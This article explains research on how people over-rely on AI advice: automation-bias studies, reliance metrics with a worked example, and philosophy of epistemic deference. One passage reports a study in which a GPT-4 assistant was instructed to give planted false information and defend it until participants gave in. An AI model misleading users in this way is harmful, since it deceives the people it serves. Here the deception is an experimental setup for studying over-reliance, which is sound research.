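# Over-reliance and cognitive dependence when people reason with AI

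## What it means to rely on an AI for thinking

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's answers more than the information available at the time justifies. Cognitive dependence is a separate condition in which a person working without the system performs worse, or gives up sooner, than if they had never used it. By the 1990s, psychologists were studying how people rely on machines such as autopilots and cockpit alarms. Much of their vocabulary still applies to people who ask a chat assistant questions.

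Breast screening readers look at mammograms (X-ray images) and decide which women to recall for further tests. In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, ten readers from the British national screening programme read 60 cases alone, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that outlined suspicious regions and scored each one. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*). The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with the AI (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*).

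These figures are not a reason to reject the tool, because the set included so many of the AI's errors (28 of 60 cases). RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes another *Radiology* study, which found that AI support made radiologists more accurate. The case still helps to separate four things that people conflate in everyday speech.

### Trust, reliance, offloading and dependence

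Trust in a tool is an attitude, while relying on it is an act. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the expectation that an agent will help achieve one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. Someone reading a mammogram relies on a detection tool when they clear a woman they would otherwise have recalled, because the tool outlined nothing on the image. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator with no time to switch on the automation will not rely on it, however much they trust it. Reliance can also occur without much trust, as when a tired reader at the end of a long list may go along with a tool they think mediocre.

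Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an outside aid while staying in charge of the result. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it more broadly as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Their examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. A screening clinic could offload the sorting of scans to an AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists such triage as one possible arrangement, along with an AI that replaces one of two human readers and an AI that advises the reader during the reading. Offloading is often sensible, but it goes wrong when people misjudge what they could have done themselves. People decide to offload based partly on such judgements, according to *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, a Neuroscience News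 summary of Risko and Gilbert's review.

Dependence would show only if somebody took the tool away. A mammogram reader who had worked with the AI for years would depend on it if they then missed more cancers without it than if they had never had it. The mammography experiment cannot detect this because the unaided reading came before the reading with AI. Experiments on loss of skill therefore put the unaided test last.

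### Answer, advice, final answer

Much of the laboratory work on reliance uses a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant answers a question, sees some advice, and answers again. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran a simple version in which 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. (The true weight was 164.) An accurate final guess entered them in a raffle for $10. The researchers then computed each participant's weight on advice:

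weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and revises their guess to 153, they have moved half the distance to the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, moving halfway is generally most accurate, but people typically move only 30–35% of the distance.

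When the answer is a category, such as "fracture" or "no fracture", researchers look at who changes their answer and in which direction. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 after incorrect feedback (9.6 among students). In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples, once alone and once with an AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make them more serious.

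Measuring reliance on an AI depends on recording the person's answer before they see the AI's. Without that first answer, researchers can't tell whether the AI persuaded the person or whether they would have reached the same conclusion alone.

People who type a question into a chat assistant often have no first answer, and nobody has recorded how far their thinking had gone, so the formula has no starting answer to subtract. The reply also comes in fluent, assured prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that this makes people readier to accept it, but found no study that tested the idea directly. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, differ even more from the laboratory design. An agent that writes a program makes many small decisions, and the user is never asked about most of them. Researchers call it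 cognitive surrender when a person adopts AI output as their own with little or no scrutiny.

When a study doesn't record people's answers before they see the AI's, it can still test for reliance by planting errors in the AI's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating attributed to a new AI product that did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The comparison shows that the suggestions influenced ratings, and by how much on average, but not whether a radiologist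 looking at a particular mammogram changed their mind or had never formed their own judgment.

### Automation bias

The standard terms for getting reliance wrong come from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, in which the operator stops monitoring or lets the machine's output settle the decision. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many false alarms to designers who overlook how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and a detector catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights. Over a thousand flights the crews will hear about eleven alarms, ten of them false, and they will learn to ignore a detector that is very accurate by most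 standards. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without regard to how the people left in the system will perform, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied misuse experimentally in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation in which they tracked a moving circle with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others, according to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

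Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

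The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that students without the aid outperformed those who had it. Skitka's fuller figures show that this was true only where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided group responded correctly to 88.67 on average and the unaided group to 83.68. The aided group gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other twelve. The experiment therefore found both a strong bias and a net benefit. But the students could in principle have gained the eleven correct responses without losing the six, since the gauges were in view throughout.

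Their questionnaires also show that people can rely on an aid they don't fully trust. The aid notified students correctly 94% of the time, but they estimated 81% on average. They still followed it against instruments they knew to be accurate. Airline pilots behaved similarly, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In a simulator, virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire alert, although they said afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

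In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested three simple remedies: a second crew member, the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and extra training. None reduced errors of omission, and only the training affected errors of commission.

Radiology studies have since found both kinds of error, though not always together. The mammography readers in the 2026 study missed cancers when the AI failed to mark them, but its false alarms did not mislead them. They cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when reading alone. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, wrong AI results increased both kinds of error. Missed abnormalities rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported a scan as normal, and false positives rose from 51.4% to at least 80.5% when it wrongly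 reported one as abnormal.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, argues that attention plays the central role in such errors. The eye-tracking data from the mammography study only partly fit that explanation. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made only slightly fewer fixations per second with the AI than without it (0.44 versus 0.47), but their sensitivity fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked directly at the cancer and dismissed it.

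If both too much and too little reliance do harm, a person's trust should match what the automation can actually do. Lee and See call this match calibration. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Distrust falls short of it, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Beyond matching capability on average, trust should rise and fall with it, which Lee and See call resolution, and should attach to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole, which they call specificity.

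### Do people shun algorithms or prefer them?

While aviation researchers worried that people followed machines too readily, psychologists who studied forecasting worried about the opposite. Many studies since the 1950s had found that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts, yet people kept choosing the experts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

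Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it in all four studies that varied this experience. The model was more accurate throughout, with human forecasters making 15–29% more error on the student task and 90–97% more on a second task about airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both forecasters perform, 83% saw the model outperform the human, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Participants consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but mostly kept their confidence in the human after seeing larger errors.

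Logg and colleagues reported what looks like the reverse. Everyone in their weight-guessing experiment received the same advice, 163 pounds, and only its stated source differed. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it was attributed to other participants.

The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after watching it err, but Logg and colleagues point out that more people in the control groups, who had not seen it perform, picked the model than the human. The studies also differ in what they compare the algorithm with. People tend to overrate their own judgement, which would count against a human adviser as well as a machine when the alternative is their own estimate. The preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg and colleagues offered participants that alternative. It was also weaker among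 national security professionals who make forecasts for their work, and they lost accuracy by giving the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did. *In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 study, found that people split about equally when asked for a plain choice between a human and an algorithm across varied settings. I would therefore be wary of any general claim about how people feel towards algorithms.

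Dietvorst's participants learned the true answer after every forecast, and seeing the model make mistakes made them less willing to use it. People who ask a chat assistant for advice often never learn whether it was right, so they may seldom notice its mistakes.

### Older experiments and stronger models

Few of the aids in these experiments resemble the AI of late 2026. Skitka's monitor followed a script, Dietvorst's model was a statistical formula, and Dratsch's AI was fictional and had a 30% error rate in the main test. Studies of real chat assistants also go out of date quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February's *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The systems of late 2026 are far more capable than those agents.

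The right amount of reliance depends on how good the AI is. Suppose a person answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the AI's errors are independent of theirs. If the AI is right 60% of the time, it is right in only 39% of their disagreements, and a person who always defers to it drops from 70% accuracy to 60%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it is right in 89% of their disagreements, and always deferring raises the person's accuracy to 95%. Researchers would find harmful over-reliance in an experiment with the weaker AI and good judgment in one with the stronger AI, even though the person behaved identically in both.

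The older experiments' findings about how people behave may well apply to AI, such as that people search less when they have an aid, or that seeing an error lowers their confidence in a machine more than in a human. But the experiments' conclusions about whether people relied too much can't be applied to AI without reassessing how accurate the AI is.

Greater accuracy may make the remaining errors harder to catch, because a person who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. Accuracy also varies by task. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. For such systems, Lee and See's specificity matters more than the overall level of trust, because a user who trusts an AI after seeing it do mathematics well may also trust it on a task it does poorly.

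## How over-reliance is defined and measured

Most studies of AI advice define over-reliance as accepting a wrong answer from the AI, and under-reliance as rejecting a right one. Researchers can apply these definitions to any single decision if they know the correct answer, which they usually do in an experiment. But the person taking the advice does not know the correct answer, and even a sensible way of using an imperfect adviser will sometimes mean accepting bad advice. Much of the argument about measurement arises because researchers judge the decision using information the person did not have at the time.

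### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. It is easy to compute, but a person who happens to think like the AI will score high even if they ignore it. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Neither measure depends on who was right.

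For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a fraction of the distance between it and their first answer. This measure distinguishes people who moved toward the advice from people who were already close to it, so *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used it alongside the plain distance between a person's final estimate and the model's. An average weight can still mislead, because 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the people adopted the advice fully and the other half ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore treats advice-taking as two steps: whether a person changes their answer and, if so, how far.

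The ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. Someone who guesses 160 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 170 gets a weight of 3.3, although the advice probably had little to do with the change. Researchers can drop such cases or cap the ratio, but the result depends on the method they choose. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports two sets of figures for one forecasting experiment. Averaging the ratio, after dropping small gaps and capping the rest between 0 and 1, gives a weight of 0.38 for an "enterprise" AI and 0.41 for a "personal" one. Fitting a single weight to all the rounds together, so that rounds with large gaps count for more, gives 0.65 and 0.55. The reversed order of the two advisers may be noise, since the confidence intervals around the fitted weights overlap widely, but the enterprise AI's 0.38 falls outside the interval around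 its 0.65.

Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the AI's advice.

### Separating persuasion from coincidence

Suppose a doctor and an AI both miss a cancer. Under the simple definition the doctor has accepted a wrong answer and so has over-relied, even if they would have missed the cancer alone. To exclude such cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask participants for an answer before the advice and another after it, and count only the cases in which the first answer differs from the AI's. They then compute two ratios:

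relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected by following the AI / all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept / all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are hard to interpret separately, because someone who always defers to the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while someone who never defers scores the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only the features behind the AI's answer. This was an improvement, but they also had lower relative self-reliance than participants who saw no examples, which a researcher reporting only the first ratio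 would have missed.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose 16 reviews so that the AI, normally 86% accurate, was right on exactly half. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation corrected 29.6% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right, and kept 71.9% of their right first answers when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the 29.6% as a sign of serious under-reliance. These participants were right on 55.5% of the reviews by themselves, so ignoring the AI would on average have produced a better score than always following it. Whether they relied on it too little depends on whether the standard is the AI's usual accuracy, which nobody had told them, or its accuracy on these reviews.

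### Judging by what the person could know

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the simple definition leads researchers to contradict themselves. In many experiments, people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more often. But when researchers sort the errors, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed it less.

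The contradiction arises because whether a decision counts as over-reliance depends on facts the person could not have had. Suppose an AI is right in nine out of ten cases, and a person is right only in the tenth and can't tell which case that is. Following the AI every time is the best the person can do, yet researchers will record every tenth case as over-reliance. Under this definition, accepting a wrong answer also counts the same whether the person was about as likely as the AI to be right or far more likely.

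The same flaw can make people look better at judging AI advice than they are. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants did not become measurably better at telling good advice from bad. They followed the AI somewhat more often, which alone improves the score if the AI is right more often than wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information available at the time of the decision.

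Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and must choose between the two answers. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each tends to be right in cases that look like this one, but not which is right this time. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level, γ, as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two answers differ:

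γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

This reliance level, γ, is the same quantity as the switch fraction. Guo and colleagues add a benchmark, defining the appropriate level of reliance as the γ of an ideal decision-maker. A person over-relies if their own γ is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower. Over-reliance in this sense is measured over a series of decisions, so accepting bad advice once is not enough to establish it.

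Because a large deviation in γ can cost little and a small one a lot, Guo and colleagues also compare scores. The rational baseline, R₀, is the score from settling on one source and following it every time:

R₀ = max(average score of the person's own answers, average score of the AI's answers)

The rational benchmark, R, is the ideal decision-maker's score. If v stands for everything visible at the time of the decision, then

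R = average over v of max(expected score of the person's answer given v, expected score of the AI's answer given v)

The difference R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. B is the score that the person actually achieved. Between B and R lies one more quantity, Rᵐ, which is the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. To find it, one ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is likely to be, then follows the AI from the top of the list until the share followed reaches γ. The shortfall from the benchmark then splits in two:

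reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases.

### An example with 100 cases

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person alone gets 60 right and the AI gets 80. They disagree on 40 cases. One of them must be right each time, so given their totals, the AI is right on 30 and the person on 10. They give the same answer on the other 60, and it is right 50 times.

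The 40 disagreements fall into two recognisable types. The AI is right on 27 of the 30 in type 1, but on only 3 of the 10 in type 2. The person follows the AI on 28 of the 40 and is right on 20 of those. They keep their own answer on the other 12 and are right on 2. Including the 50 they got right when they agreed with the AI, they have 72 correct answers.

The AI was wrong in ten of its disagreements with this person, who adopted its answer in eight of them. That is a wrong-advice acceptance rate of 80%, which is serious over-reliance by the simple definition. The person's relative self-reliance is 20% and their relative AI reliance is 67%. The natural advice would be to trust the AI less.

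The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on all 30 type 1 cases and none of the type 2 cases, so the appropriate reliance level is 30/40, or 0.75. The person's level is 28/40, or 0.70, so they under-rely slightly.

| Score | How to reach it | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline, R₀ | Always follow the AI | 80 |
| Rational benchmark, R | Follow the AI on type 1 only: 50 + 27 + 7 | 84 |
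| Best score at the person's reliance level, Rᵐ | Follow the AI on 28 of the type 1 cases | 82.4 |
| Actual score, B | What the person did | 72 |

The 82.4 is the sum of 25.2 right answers from following the AI on 28 type 1 cases (28 × 0.9), 0.2 from keeping one's own answer on the other two, 7 from keeping it on all of type 2, and the 50. The possible gain from choosing case by case is 84 − 80 = 4. Reliance loss is therefore (84 − 82.4)/4 = 0.4, and discrimination loss is (82.4 − 72)/4 = 2.6. The total loss is three times the possible gain, and nearly all of it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

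They did worse than chance at choosing when to follow the AI. If they had followed it on 28 of the 40 disagreements picked at random, they could have expected 21 right answers from following it and 3 from keeping their own, bringing their total to 74. Telling them to trust the AI less would make their results worse unless they also learned to recognise type 2. The ideal decision-maker would also fail the simple test. They would make the best possible use of what they could see by following the AI on every type 1 case and rejecting it on every type 2 case. But they would still accept three wrong answers and refuse three right ones, and a researcher would record all six as failures of reliance.

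### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to data from three published experiments. In one, a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with various kinds of help from an AI. Lai and Tan had ranked the kinds of help by how well people did and how often they accepted the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues found that always following the AI would have beaten the participants in every condition, and that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from also having the human answers. They concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together, because the AI was so much better than the people. The breakdown did explain why people who saw the AI's accuracy did better than people who saw a heatmap of the words behind its verdict. Both groups had about the same reliance loss, but those who saw the accuracy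 had a smaller discrimination loss.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided such a mismatch by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. On questions from the American law school admission test, people using the AI outscored both people working alone and the AI alone, but explanations of its answers did not raise scores further. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, since explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, as in the example above. A designer who accepted the original diagnosis would try to lower people's trust in the AI generally, but participants mainly needed help seeing which of its answers to doubt.

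In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the case, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without improving their choice of which cases to rely on the AI for. However, the other group never recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, so the human side of the calculation has to be estimated for them.

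All three reanalyses face a technical difficulty, because estimating how often the AI is right in a given type of case requires several cases that look alike, and no two hotel reviews do. Guo and colleagues mainly used a version of the benchmark that treats each case as its own type, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the answer. This reintroduces the hindsight they object to and sets the standard too high. In the worked example, it would raise the benchmark from 84 to 90, because someone with hindsight would choose correctly in all 40 disagreements. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this version is an upper bound, and report that their conclusions held under a second version that groups similar cases together.

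### What researchers were measuring by 2026

The framework has not replaced the older measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments intended to measure appropriate reliance, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, defined as accepting wrong advice, and 8 reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 experiments, and seven experiments simulated the AI.

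Studies that report "over-reliance" may not even be doing the same sum. In the worked example, the person wrongly followed the AI eight times. Divided by the ten disagreements in which the AI was wrong, that is 80%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides by all 40 disagreements, which makes it 20%. Under what they call the traditional view, every wrong answer shared with the AI counts, including the ten that the person would have given anyway, and the rate becomes 18 out of 20, or 90%. Anyone comparing rates across studies needs to check the denominator. (The review's own appendix prints the formula for weight of advice upside down, so that moving halfway to the advice would give 2 instead of 0.5.)

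All of these measures need a task with a known answer, and most also need the participant's initial answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen with a GPT-4 assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to give certain wrong information and to stand by it if challenged. For the summary and the trip, a participant's over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in their final text. For the ranking, it was the difference between their performance with the assistant and without it.

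Liu and colleagues used a browser extension to log clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. They cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to condense each window into a short list of numbers, and grouped similar windows. Of the 154 groups, 54 were consistent enough to use, and 18 of these were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance.

High and low scorers differed in five ways. When planning the trip, high scorers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while low scorers did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. Low scorers were also more likely to read through the task before turning to the assistant. In the ranking task, high scorers went back to the chat for each item, while low scorers read the reply once and finished on their own. In the summary task, high scorers moved quickly to obvious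 places on the page and pasted large blocks, while low scorers made small corrections. The fifth pattern appeared in only nine people, all high scorers, who paused, typed a follow-up question challenging the assistant, and then gave in. One participant described discussing a disagreement with the assistant until "it convinced me".

This last group shows that the logs are easy to misread, because a pause and a sceptical question look like careful checking from the outside. Liu and colleagues also point out that a 15-minute limit, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could produce the same behaviour, and that they had too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. They calibrated the signs against errors they had planted in an assistant that never backed down. With an accurate assistant, pasting its answer unedited might be the quickest way to a good result. Researchers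 can use the patterns to judge how closely people are checking, but whether people are checking too little still depends on how good the AI is.

Measuring people once also misses any change with practice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance accounted for repeated exposure. It proposes measuring four effects at each point in time. Suppose that on the twentieth day of a trial, doctors who have never had the algorithm decide correctly in 70% of cases. The figure is 78% for doctors who first receive it that day, 74% for doctors who have had it throughout, and 66% for doctors who had it from the start but lose it that day.

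The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 8 points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-time users and first-time users, here −4 points. The two add up to the global effect of 4 points, which is all that an ordinary trial comparing "always" with "never" would measure. The skilling effect is the difference between doctors who have just lost the algorithm and doctors who never had it, here also −4 points. This deficit is how cognitive dependence would show up in a trial.

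To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi use a stepped double wedge design, which randomly assigns some people to have the algorithm throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to start or stop on different dates. A common alternative is to decide at random, case by case, whether the doctor sees the algorithm's advice. That gives biased results if habits carry over, because the doctor who decides the "unaided" cases has been using the algorithm on all the others. The stepped double wedge design needs many more people, since a trial with 20 periods has 40 different schedules to fill. If the algorithm's benefit fades with use, the design also can't show whether people have stopped questioning the algorithm or stopped listening to it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out.

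### When there is no first answer

Guo and colleagues assume that a person can form their own answer and consults the AI's before deciding. They acknowledge that the measurement is inaccurate when someone takes the AI's answer without thinking or ignores it. When people go to a chat assistant without an answer of their own, there is nothing for the AI's answer to disagree with, so the reliance level is undefined.

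Researchers can ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. But asking may change the behaviour under study. If Guo and colleagues are right about the re-arrest experiment, people who answer first rely on the AI more appropriately than people who see its prediction immediately. Laboratory studies would then tend to underestimate over-reliance among people who ask the AI before thinking about the question.

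If the person in the worked example had copied all 100 of the AI's answers without thinking about any of the cases, they would have got 80 right, eight more than they got by choosing for themselves. Researchers could still compare that 80 with the 60 that similar people get alone, but they could not compute a reliance level for this person or divide the four-point shortfall from the benchmark of 84 into two kinds of loss. That benchmark may not be the right standard here, because it depends on the person having worked out 100 answers unaided.

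*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) brings that effort into the calculation. A person who trusts the AI and weighs the effort of solving a problem against the stakes will accept its answer when

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and the effort of working out the answer is equivalent to losing 0.2 points, a person who would be right 80% of the time alone does slightly better by accepting the answer of an AI that is right 71% of the time. Guo and colleagues' measures score only the decision itself, so they would class this as over-reliance if the person did it regularly. The person may still have good reason to do it, though an employer or a patient who is harmed by the errors may disagree.

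Guo and colleagues' framework also requires the decision-maker to pick one of two answers, but with numerical estimates a mixture of the two is often better than either. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) therefore takes as its ideal a person who combines the AI's information with their own and discounts the part they already knew. A better AI always helps such a person, but it helps less when they are more expert or when its information overlaps more with theirs. People who write with a chat assistant do more than combine information, since they may keep one of its claims, rewrite another and delete a third. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI often produces work with no single correct version, and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for it.

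*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that starts from the information a person had before the AI replied. For a doctor choosing a treatment, the baseline is the best decision that anyone could make from this information alone, and the benchmark is the best decision that anyone could make after also reading the AI's advice as worded. The gap between the two is the value of the advice, and researchers can measure how much of that value doctors capture. This suits chat assistants better than counting how often people switch answers, because it applies to advice in prose and does not require people to commit to an answer beforehand. It can show that a doctor made poor use of the AI's advice, but not whether the doctor had thought about the patient before reading it.

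## When it is reasonable to take an AI's word

The ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework knows how often an AI is right in cases like the one at hand. People asking a single question seldom know that, but they still have to decide whether to believe the answer. Philosophers use the term "epistemic deference" for believing something because a source one judges better placed to know says so. They developed most of their arguments about it by considering doctors, scientists and religious leaders, and have only recently applied them to AI.

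### Depending on what one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. In his analysis, a layperson in this position has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. The layperson's reasons concern the expert's training and inquiries, and can be sound even if the layperson could never understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig argues that such beliefs must count as rational. Otherwise, the more a society found out, the less rational its members would be, because each would hold more beliefs they could not check.

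Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. No author could have done this alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group knows it.

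Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Someone who reads up on an illness and diagnoses themselves will generally form a belief that is less well supported than that of someone who takes a doctor's word. This kind of dependence is not a fault. It differs from cognitive dependence because a patient who trusts a cardiologist does not become worse at cardiology.

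Hardwig's layperson still has some protection against bad experts, since they can consult other experts about an expert and refuse to defer to one who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Hardwig also requires that any chain of people vouching for one another end with someone who has the evidence. Both points are harder to apply to a chat assistant. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) compares the ways people judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem. It is also unclear whether an AI at the end of the chain "has" evidence in the sense Hardwig requires.

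### Can an AI be an authority?

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes authorities from experts. An expert knows far more about a subject than most people do, whereas an authority only has to be substantially better placed to know than the person asking. A grandmother can therefore be her grandchild's authority on how fish breathe, but someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. By this standard, many AI systems look like authorities for many of their users.

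The main argument against calling AI systems authorities is that an authority must know or understand its subject, which requires beliefs, and language models have none. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald points out that people nevertheless relate to these systems much as novices relate to experts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, summarises the three responses Hauswald considers: deny that the systems are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald changes the definition. In his account, deferring to an AI means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to settle what one believes. This is reasonable if the outputs are reliably connected with the truth.

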